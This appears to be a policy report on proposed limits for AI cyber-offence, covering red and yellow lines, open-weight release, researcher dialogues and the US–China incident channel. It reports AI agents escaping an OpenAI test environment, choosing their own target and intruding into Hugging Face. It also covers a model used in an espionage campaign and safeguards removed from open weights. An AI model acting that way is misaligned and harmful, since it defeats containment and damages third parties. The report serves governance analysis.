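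The prohibitions they discussed do not fit these risks well. One would ban models capable of hiding secret messages in their output, and the other would keep models that haven't had a rigorous security audit away from sensitive data and infrastructure. Neither would stop a developer from releasing a model that finds and exploits zero-days. The list of risks also treats finding unknown flaws as unacceptable in itself, even though software makers have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

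The European Union's AI Act already imposes binding duties on companies that develop the most advanced models. Companies can meet these duties by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The code's definition of cyber-offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", where a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for attackers or significantly increases the damage they could do. Its examples include automated flaw discovery and exploit writing.

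This is broader than the Beijing clause because it includes help to a human attacker. But it is also less strict, because the code doesn't forbid any particular ability. A developer has to assess the risk, reduce it and decide whether what remains is acceptable by criteria it sets itself. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about equally capable models and both comply.

Chinese researchers have put more weight on early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" to signal that a model is approaching a dangerous level, before it crosses a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, built their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework on this idea in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model approaching a yellow line should receive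 stronger protection and additional oversight before work continues. The framework is voluntary and meant as an example for developers to adopt.

The current version is Framework 2.0. In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai (Zhipu) published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adopts the same red and yellow lines. It sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend a red one until they have evaluated it again. Because nobody can supervise downloaded weights, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

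The meaning of "red lines" in the Chinese framework has varied. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on the first version, calls them "intolerable thresholds", whereas Tse and colleagues call them unacceptable outcomes. A developer can test a model against a threshold before release, but an outcome such as a blackout would happen afterwards.

Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on "societal resilience", a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with well-maintained networks and unacceptable in one without them. That is reasonable for a national rule, but published weights are available in every country at once. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country, which the framework does not require.

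Company thresholds work much like the yellow lines. Nearly all published company safety policies set a trigger for offensive cyber capability, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Under the Beijing clause, a model that can attack well-defended systems without human direction should arguably not exist.

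All these texts address large-scale harm, and most treat automation as the main reason for alarm. The London signatories and Tse and colleagues also agree that open weights need more caution, because a release is irreversible. The texts disagree mainly about what should happen when a model reaches the boundary. Depending on the text, its developer should never have built it, should suspend its release, or may release it with better safeguards.

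### The undefined words

"Autonomously" could mean that no human takes part, that a human names a target and the AI does the rest, or that the AI chooses the target itself. Most real operations fall somewhere between these. If the boundary only covered attacks in which no human takes part, a developer could avoid it by adding a button that a person must press before each attack.

The Beijing statement does not put a figure on "serious". A loss of $1 million could close a small company but would barely affect a large bank. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes a hospital having to turn patients away, but it is unclear whether it includes the theft of government files. The EU's reporting rules have a similar gap. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.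 The deadline therefore depends partly on a company's own view of what is serious.

"Critical infrastructure" looks like a firmer term, and the London signatories give examples such as hospitals, water supplies, the electrical grid, financial markets and air traffic control. American, Chinese and European laws each define the term for domestic purposes, but their lists differ. A shared boundary would need a common list, and some entries would be contentious. One example is Hugging Face, which is not conventional infrastructure but hosts models that developers around the world depend on.

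The Global Call's supporters suggest that drafters settle such disputes by first describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them. For example, it would be clearly acceptable for a model to find a flaw in a file that the file's owner has supplied, and clearly unacceptable for an agent to enter a working hospital's network without instructions and lock its records.

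### The Beijing clause in five cases

Suppose a company hires testers to break into its own network, and they leave the whole job to an AI agent. Nobody would call this an attack, because the company has given permission and suffers no loss. But the clause limits what a system is able to do, and an agent that can complete the test unaided could do the same to a company that had not consented. On that reading, the clause forbids the testers' agent. It would probably forbid GPT-6.2 Astra too. OpenAI could reply that AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, and that the "AI system" it sells includes them. The statement does not settle whether "system" means the model or the whole product.

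The agents that left OpenAI's test environment in July chose their own target, so they acted autonomously on any reading. But access to some of Hugging Face's datasets and credentials is hard to describe as a serious financial loss, so the clause might not cover this attack if it applied only to attacks that had happened. The clause fits better as a limit on what models can do, since models capable of this attack could also do worse. Even so, a plain duty to isolate such tests would have been more useful to OpenAI's engineers.

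According to Anthropic, human operators in the 2025 campaign chose the targets, built a framework around Claude to carry out the attacks, and reviewed its work at various points. The suspected state could therefore argue that the clause does not cover its espionage, because the attack was not autonomous and copying documents causes no financial loss. The clause also binds AI systems, not intelligence agencies, so a government could accept it and keep spying with human supervision.

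A criminal who modifies an open-weight model may cause serious losses, but also directs the attack, which again raises the question of autonomy. The clause can have an effect only before the developer publishes the weights, so its interpretation hardly matters after that, and the method of assessing the model before release is important. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through further training. Such a group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for unskilled users to download. Sometimes further training is unnecessary. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, as released, would help an agent develop exploits.

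In the last case, a defensive tool searches a company's software for flaws and writes an exploit for each one to confirm that it is real. Anthropic describes a similar use, in which researchers at a US national laboratory had Claude emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The tool harms nobody, and it arguably does not "execute" attacks if it never runs its exploits outside a closed copy of the software. But that restriction comes from how the owner set it up. The underlying model can probably attack a live system too, so a strict limit on ability would forbid this tool along with the penetration test.

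The clause would fit these cases better if it depended on permission. It would say that an agent must not enter a computer system without the owner's consent, regardless of human supervision or the size of the loss. This would allow the hired test and the defensive tool but forbid the Hugging Face intrusion. It would also forbid the espionage operation, so governments would resist it. The criminal would break this rule as readily as existing laws, so open-weight models would need a separate rule about release.

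### Would a boundary disarm defenders?

A limit on skill would also restrict useful work. Training a model to be a better programmer may also make it better at spotting security flaws, as KrASIA notes in its coverage of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The company says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A developer that obeyed a ban on this skill would have left many of those flaws for others to find.

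A boundary that simply forbade models to find or exploit flaws would, like a ban on foreign models, take the tool away from those who obeyed, while criminals and intelligence agencies kept theirs. This is a convincing argument against any such boundary. Hugging Face's investigators met a mild version of the problem when American models refused to analyse the attack on their company.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is not a promising safeguard against AI cyber-offence. Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the most durable protections for open-weight models, because users cannot reactivate something the model never learned, but they add that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering seems better suited to biology, where a developer can leave out specialised texts about pathogens, than to hacking, which draws on ordinary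 programming. The London signatories recommend it for biological risks and do not mention it for cyber-attacks.

One reply to the objection is to limit what AI agents may do rather than how skilled they can become. Developers could keep improving models that find flaws, provided that their agents attack only systems whose owners have agreed. This preserves nearly all the defensive benefit. It works for closed models, whose developers can watch for violations, but offers little protection once the weights are public.

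Another is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group of defenders before releasing it more widely. The defenders use the interval to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks and let selected security partners work with the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

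After the short delay, Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic have a more lasting requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to warn the maintainers of a few hundred projects, but probably not enough for hospitals and factories to install the repairs. A rule could tie the end of the delay to progress with those repairs instead of a fixed date. This would be consistent with the London signatories' position, since they want time for "risk evaluation and remediation" but do not say how long.

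Access for vetted defenders could continue after the general release of a weaker version. Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations, as Baptista and Chen reported. Vetted access answers much of the objection for large companies, which have security departments and can pass a review. It helps less for a volunteer who maintains widely used software alone, or a company that has just discovered an intruder and cannot wait for approval. Z.ai partly addresses the volunteers' problem by letting open-source maintainers ask it to scan their code with a GLM model, so they receive the list of flaws without needing the model itself.

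Vetting becomes harder when the defender is in a rival country. The London signatories want governments to support early access for "validated defenders", but do not specify who should validate them. A Chinese hospital and an American one may run the same software with the same flaw. If Anthropic approves only the American hospital and Z.ai approves only the Chinese one, each hospital will have to hope that the other country's defenders report any flaws they find.

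## How researchers' meetings produce proposals

The scientists who signed the Beijing clause had no power to negotiate for their countries. They met in what diplomats call "track 2" talks, which are unofficial meetings of researchers, former officials and company staff. "Track 1" talks are between government representatives. Several of the proposed safety boundaries for AI cyber-offence began in track 2 talks, so it matters who attends them and whether governments act on the results.

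### From invitation to joint text

Unofficial talks between the United States and China usually have a convener from each country. In October 2025, the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held four days of talks on the digital economy in Beijing, the eighth round of their series. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and companies spoke off the record, then agreed on a text for publication. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) lists the members of both delegations but does not show who argued for what.

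Funding is harder to trace. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names the hosts or conveners of three of the first four meetings, but no donors. Singapore runs a similar conference with a secretariat made up mostly of government employees, so the state bears at least part of the cost. Funders can influence the agenda and the guest list even if they don't interfere with the drafting.

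An off-the-record rule lets participants try out ideas their governments have not approved. R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, says in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the outcome and can pick up an idea later or ignore it. He adds that serving officials don't have time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of every issue, so they rely on outsiders for some of this work.

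At the Venice meeting of IDAIS in September 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. They based a joint statement on those discussions, and on the second day they presented it to a group of policymakers and worked with them on how to carry it out. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists took their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Some of the exchange is never written down. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, American participants in two forums in China in 2026 recall side meetings and conversations over meals as well as the formal sessions.

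### IDAIS from Oxford to London

Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety near Oxford in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its participants called generally for coordinated research and governance. The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the red lines. In Venice that September, the participants called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI systems that deceive their developers and asked for an international body to coordinate standards for verifiable red lines.

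The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has hosted the recent meetings with local partners. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, which covers the Venice meeting, describes the forum as a project of FAR.AI.

The latest meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was the first to put cyber-attacks at the top of the agenda. In the statement, which Tsinghua University published, the signatories called for more than thresholds and delayed releases. They urged the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for attack skills and to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They predicted that within a year, attackers with minimal resources would gain some abilities that only states used to have, and thought some damage was already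 likely because preparation had lagged. Seven months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the prediction about access looks sound so far.

A signature matters more when the signatory helps decide what a company releases. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic. But the signatory lists IDAIS published for the first four statements include no employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Moonshot, four companies whose models featured in the security disputes of 2026.

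### Brookings and Tsinghua on cyber risk

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened experts on AI in national security since 2019, according to Tech Policy Press. This dialogue is closer to traditional diplomacy than IDAIS is. A related public event in January 2025 included foreign-policy scholars from Beijing and Shanghai and the head of an American wargaming centre (transcript in Brookings, 2025).

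Edelman and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, discussed the dialogue on the sidelines of a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Edelman said it rested on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. He compared it to the Cold War, when American and Soviet representatives could still discuss dangers to both countries. He worried most that AI might lead the two governments into a conflict neither intended.

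Edelman said both countries feared that non-state actors would use AI for hacking and biological weapons. Hass thought the most pressing subject for renewed official talks was AI's ability to worsen cyber threats and endanger critical infrastructure. Edelman was also struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than even the Chinese government could manage. American officials have complained of this for years, but he considered it an important admission from China.

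Criminals and terrorists are an easier subject than the two governments' own hacking, because neither side has to accuse the other. Edelman recalls that when President Obama raised hacking with Xi at their Sunnylands summit, he complained in particular about the theft of intellectual property. An agreement against non-state attackers would not have settled that complaint, and it would not cover a state's espionage today. The London statement focuses on non-state actors, so it has the same gap.

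Hass described progress over the seven years as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly became more productive. That is a fair reason not to judge the series by one bad meeting, but the same explanation could be given for a series that never achieved anything.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The Paris AI summit in February, where the hosts focused on economic benefits, had disappointed many safety researchers. The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) quotes Max Tegmark, one of the organisers, as saying the mood in Singapore was "exactly the opposite of Paris".

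The participants drafted their text more slowly than those at IDAIS. A committee of eight, from Tsinghua, Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere, prepared a consultation draft from existing research agendas. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after deployment. The contributors wrote as individuals, not for their employers.

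The text leaves out policy research by design and does not set a safety boundary for cyber-offence. It comes closest when it suggests that a system able to give attackers substantial help might pose an unacceptable risk. This narrow scope probably made agreement easier, because nobody had to decide which company should hold back a model. Song and colleagues argue that competitors can share some safety work without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety while competing to sell aircraft.

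The second conference, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. Cyber-attacks were much more prominent than at the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends harder tests of models' attack skills, faster repair of software flaws and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled incidents. It also calls for developers to test what an open-weight model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. It added a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand and recover from attacks, because prevention had not stopped the growth in misuse.

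The 2026 contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appears on the 2025 list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had staff on both lists. This is useful progress for a series about research priorities, because these companies would have to do much of the testing.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Safety research with a rival can also backfire. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways this could happen:

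- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology.
- A hostile partner could use the cooperation to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of research.

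| Area | Example | Main dangers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security; a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | States or companies shape the standard to their own advantage | Less challenging |
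| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses it, tampers with it or learns about national systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous capabilities | Test methods help a rival improve its model; testers gain access to sensitive systems | More challenging |

Verification does relatively well because an inspector can often confirm a specific claim without learning much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols also do relatively well because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The United States set a precedent for giving safety technology to a rival in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.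 The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Rivals could probably cooperate on some evaluations and infrastructure, such as general testing software and tests of whether a model produces false or biased content. But Bucknall and colleagues use cyber-offence as an example of the harder cases. A joint test of attack skills may reveal sensitive information, and a joint study of how AI might damage a country's networks could require detailed knowledge of those networks.

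Both Singapore reports cite this paper when they list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation. They specify "certain" evaluations, but a reader could easily miss that the harder cyber tests the reports recommend are among the most difficult to share. The London statement from IDAIS mostly avoids this problem by calling on each leading country to develop its own testing capacity.

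The paper's verdicts are expert judgements about risk, and the researchers did not try to weigh the risks against the benefits in each area. Two of the researchers, including joint first author Saad Siddiqui, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS, so they had some interest in finding topics that rivals could discuss safely. However, the paper's examples of possible leaks are convincing.

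### Evidence that the meetings changed policy

The organisers' own claims are the weakest evidence. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines, but officials can praise famous visitors without committing their government to anything, and IDAIS does not identify these officials or report anything they did afterwards.

A stronger claim is that unofficial talks helped bring about the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork. DefenseScoop (2024), reporting on another unofficial US–China meeting, in Thailand, quotes a similar view that without such talks, AI probably would not have been among the seven results the two presidents had to announce. Both accounts are plausible, but neither records the presidents' advisers explaining why they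 chose the subject.

Unofficial talks may have put AI on the agenda, but they did not ensure a productive meeting. The US government called the Geneva discussions "candid and constructive" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Hass later called the attempt "shambolic", because the two governments had arrived expecting different agendas and outcomes.

The best evidence concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of work by influential Chinese experts. Their interest began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and grew as they took part in international discussions, including the 2023 summit in Britain. Contact with foreign researchers therefore probably affected Chinese policy, but this evidence does not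 isolate the effect of IDAIS. Carnegie is also not fully independent of IDAIS, since its president signed the Venice statement.

Similar language is weaker evidence of influence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety research institute, quotes Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Two years earlier, in Venice, IDAIS participants had asked for emergency preparedness. Xi's advisers may have taken the idea from them, from China's existing emergency planning, or from the news.

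The meetings may have had one effect on cyber-offence. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 matched what the London signatories had recommended four months earlier. The company's leaders had signed earlier IDAIS statements, so they probably knew the argument. But Anthropic had already restricted a powerful model in April, and Zhipu may instead have been following its competitor's example.

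Counting the statements that recommend the same policy would exaggerate its support, because they come partly from the same people. All four founders of IDAIS sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore conference, and Bengio also co-wrote the Bucknall paper. Ideas pass easily between these groups.

In October 2026 some of the same scientists signed an open letter with about 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio. It called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyber-attacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The Shanghai participants had asked for an international body on red lines 15 months earlier, and scientists evidently still felt that governments had not done enough.

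### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that participants cannot bind their governments. Edelman agrees, but says unofficial talks are for exploring ideas that officials can then adopt or reject. That is reasonable, but the deniability that makes the talks possible also means neither country can rely on what the other's participants promise. Even a company leader's signature does not determine what the company will do. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing clause in 2024, and by September 2026 the company had published a model that could build complete exploits on its own.

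Governments also need someone to receive technical proposals. Yang (2026) points out in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the official channel that emerged from the September 2026 summit for now links the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no standing technical body.

Another objection is that Chinese participants may not speak freely. Some have close ties to the state. The signatories in Shanghai included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and staff of a think tank under the industry ministry. Off-the-record rules keep their remarks out of newspapers, but don't necessarily protect them from their own government. Still, someone with a career to protect is unlikely to sign a text that Beijing strongly opposes, so a Chinese signature gives foreigners some idea of what the Chinese government would tolerate, though much less of what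 the signatory privately believes. American participants have constraints too, since former officials cannot disclose classified information and company staff must protect trade secrets.

China-US Focus criticises recent unofficial AI talks because most participants have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. This criticism fits the Brookings dialogue better than IDAIS or Singapore, where computer scientists have led the work. A boundary for AI cyber-offence needs both engineers, who can judge whether a threshold is measurable, and diplomats, who can judge whether intelligence agencies would accept it.

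The hardest objection to dismiss is that a researcher who explains how to get the best hacking performance from a model may help a rival country's researchers do the same. One proposal, which Tsinghua AIIG reported from a meeting with US Senator Bernie Sanders, is to create "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technologies and shared monitoring. These zones would give researchers clearer permission to cooperate, but they could still learn attack techniques from one another. It is safer to limit what researchers discuss. For example, two delegations can agree that a model must be tested once it can break into a certain kind of network, without showing each other how their own best model got in.

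## The US–China government talks and the incident channel

Only governments can commit their countries to an understanding reached by researchers. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, a standing line that either government can use to warn or question the other about a serious AI incident. They had neither agreed on any limit on AI cyber-offence nor published rules for using the channel.

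### From Geneva to New York

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations held their first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed technological risks and global governance, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News. The programme's chronology lists no second session before 2026. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents reached a narrow understanding that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

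Accounts of the next step differ. CCTV News reports that President Trump and Xi agreed to begin intergovernmental AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it. The CCTV report also quotes Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying that the two sides had an agreement in principle in May. That would fit both versions, since the leaders may have liked the idea without settling who would meet or when.

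Beijing said little publicly about the talks over the summer. Asked on 7 September about reports that talks would take place within weeks, a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in contact about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). The next day US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but the talks went ahead.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, mainly to discuss trade. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two governments now had an AI dialogue, and that its next meeting might be in two months. He added that the United States had proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

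China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson discusses tariffs, the planned trade and investment councils and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, but gives AI only one sentence. Including AI in the trade talks has an advantage, because the New York meeting was already their eighth round and the negotiators report directly to the two presidents. But it also means that a dispute over tariffs could disrupt the AI dialogue. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, the US trade representative said, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site.

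Bessent told CNBC that the United States wanted protocols that would let the two governments agree on the main AI risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace, as reported in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He did not suggest that governments should limit what laboratories build or test, in effect leaving the laboratories to police themselves. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face intrusion and said that laboratories must answer for their own conduct and could slow down their research whenever they liked.

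Bessent was right about who was to blame, but self-policing is a weak basis for an international agreement. If the US government leaves restraint to OpenAI and Anthropic, it cannot offer China their restraint in exchange for restraint by Moonshot or Zhipu. China also could not accuse the US of breaking a promise when an American test escaped. A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so the freedom to slow down is worth less than Bessent suggested.

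### What both governments agreed in Washington

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Each government then published its own summary of the results.

The American summary is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one came from the State Council. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which match closely. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both say the countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would occur "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one,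 so only the American wording allowed for an earlier meeting.

The texts also use different names. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, so the White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) relays the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the State Council's text, published hours later, still uses "AI". The discrepancy matters mainly because it shows that one government's claim of an agreement is poor evidence that the other has accepted it, and several later claims about AI come from only one government.

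The two sides also agreed in Washington to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to China's foreign ministry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. An AI failure on a warship might therefore be handled through the military line, the AI channel or both.

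China sees the bilateral dialogue as an addition to wider talks. Three days after the visit ended, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough of a framework to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson said that China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

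### What only one side announced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The US government had announced tighter controls on Chinese access to advanced chips three days earlier, but the meeting was friendly.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, give the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump. Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not record Trump agreeing to this. Trump listed "superintelligence", farm products and energy among the subjects on which the countries should work together. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for stable relations, but Yang and Wang do not say whether it will cover AI, and they do not mention the incident channel or the dialogue.

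Trump went further, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation to control superintelligence and would not allow it. The announcement therefore gave laboratories no rules to comply with.

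The most specific claim came from Bessent on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. If Xi did agree, the understanding reached in Lima now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account contains only the general phrase about human control, so for now Bessent's statement is the only evidence for the claim.

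Even if both governments confirmed it, this rule would barely restrict AI cyber-offence. Like the Beijing clause, it would still let intelligence agencies hack under human supervision. It would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they belonged to a company. In the same interview, Bessent raised cyber-attacks as a reason for competition, arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

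### The round due in November

Both governments had ideas for the November round. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The testing exchange he described was the closest either government came to a safety boundary. If officials compared how they test a model's attack skills, they might later agree on a result that should delay its release. But exchanging methods would not commit either side to such an agreement, and China's public summary in September had not listed testing as a subject.

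*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account associated with the state broadcaster, sets out Chinese hopes for the talks. It cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that they first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. It also says other countries should have a voice.

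The items on both lists remained proposals. The lists overlap on the meaning of serious risk, but only the American one includes testing before release, and only the Chinese one includes consequences for silence.

Whether the round took place is unconfirmed. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Five days after Trump and Xi met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. By contrast, the trade council that the two leaders set up had publicly held its first meeting on 13 November.

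The officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a separate round. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, and He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting. They may also have met privately, or let the date pass without meeting. Neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a document on AI risks or rules for the channel, so any round held there produced no public result. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

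Abiri thinks the September agreement was a good first step but addresses the problem too late, since governments report an incident only after it has happened. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. For cyber-offence, that is the more important subject. The United States could use the channel to tell China about an escaped American agent, but nothing the two governments have agreed would require the American laboratory to isolate its next test.

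### How an incident channel works

A telephone number would be of little use in an emergency unless officials also knew when to call, what to say and what the other government must do in response. EconoTimes reports that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

| Part | What it has to settle | Public by early December 2026 |
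|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents oblige a government to send a message | General phrases such as "serious incidents" |
| Named contact | Which office sends and receives messages at any hour | The politicians who lead the talks, but no office or staff |
| Minimum message | What the first warning must contain | Nothing |
| Duty to reply | How soon the other government must answer, and with what | Nothing |
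| Follow-up | Who investigates, shares evidence and reports back | Nothing |

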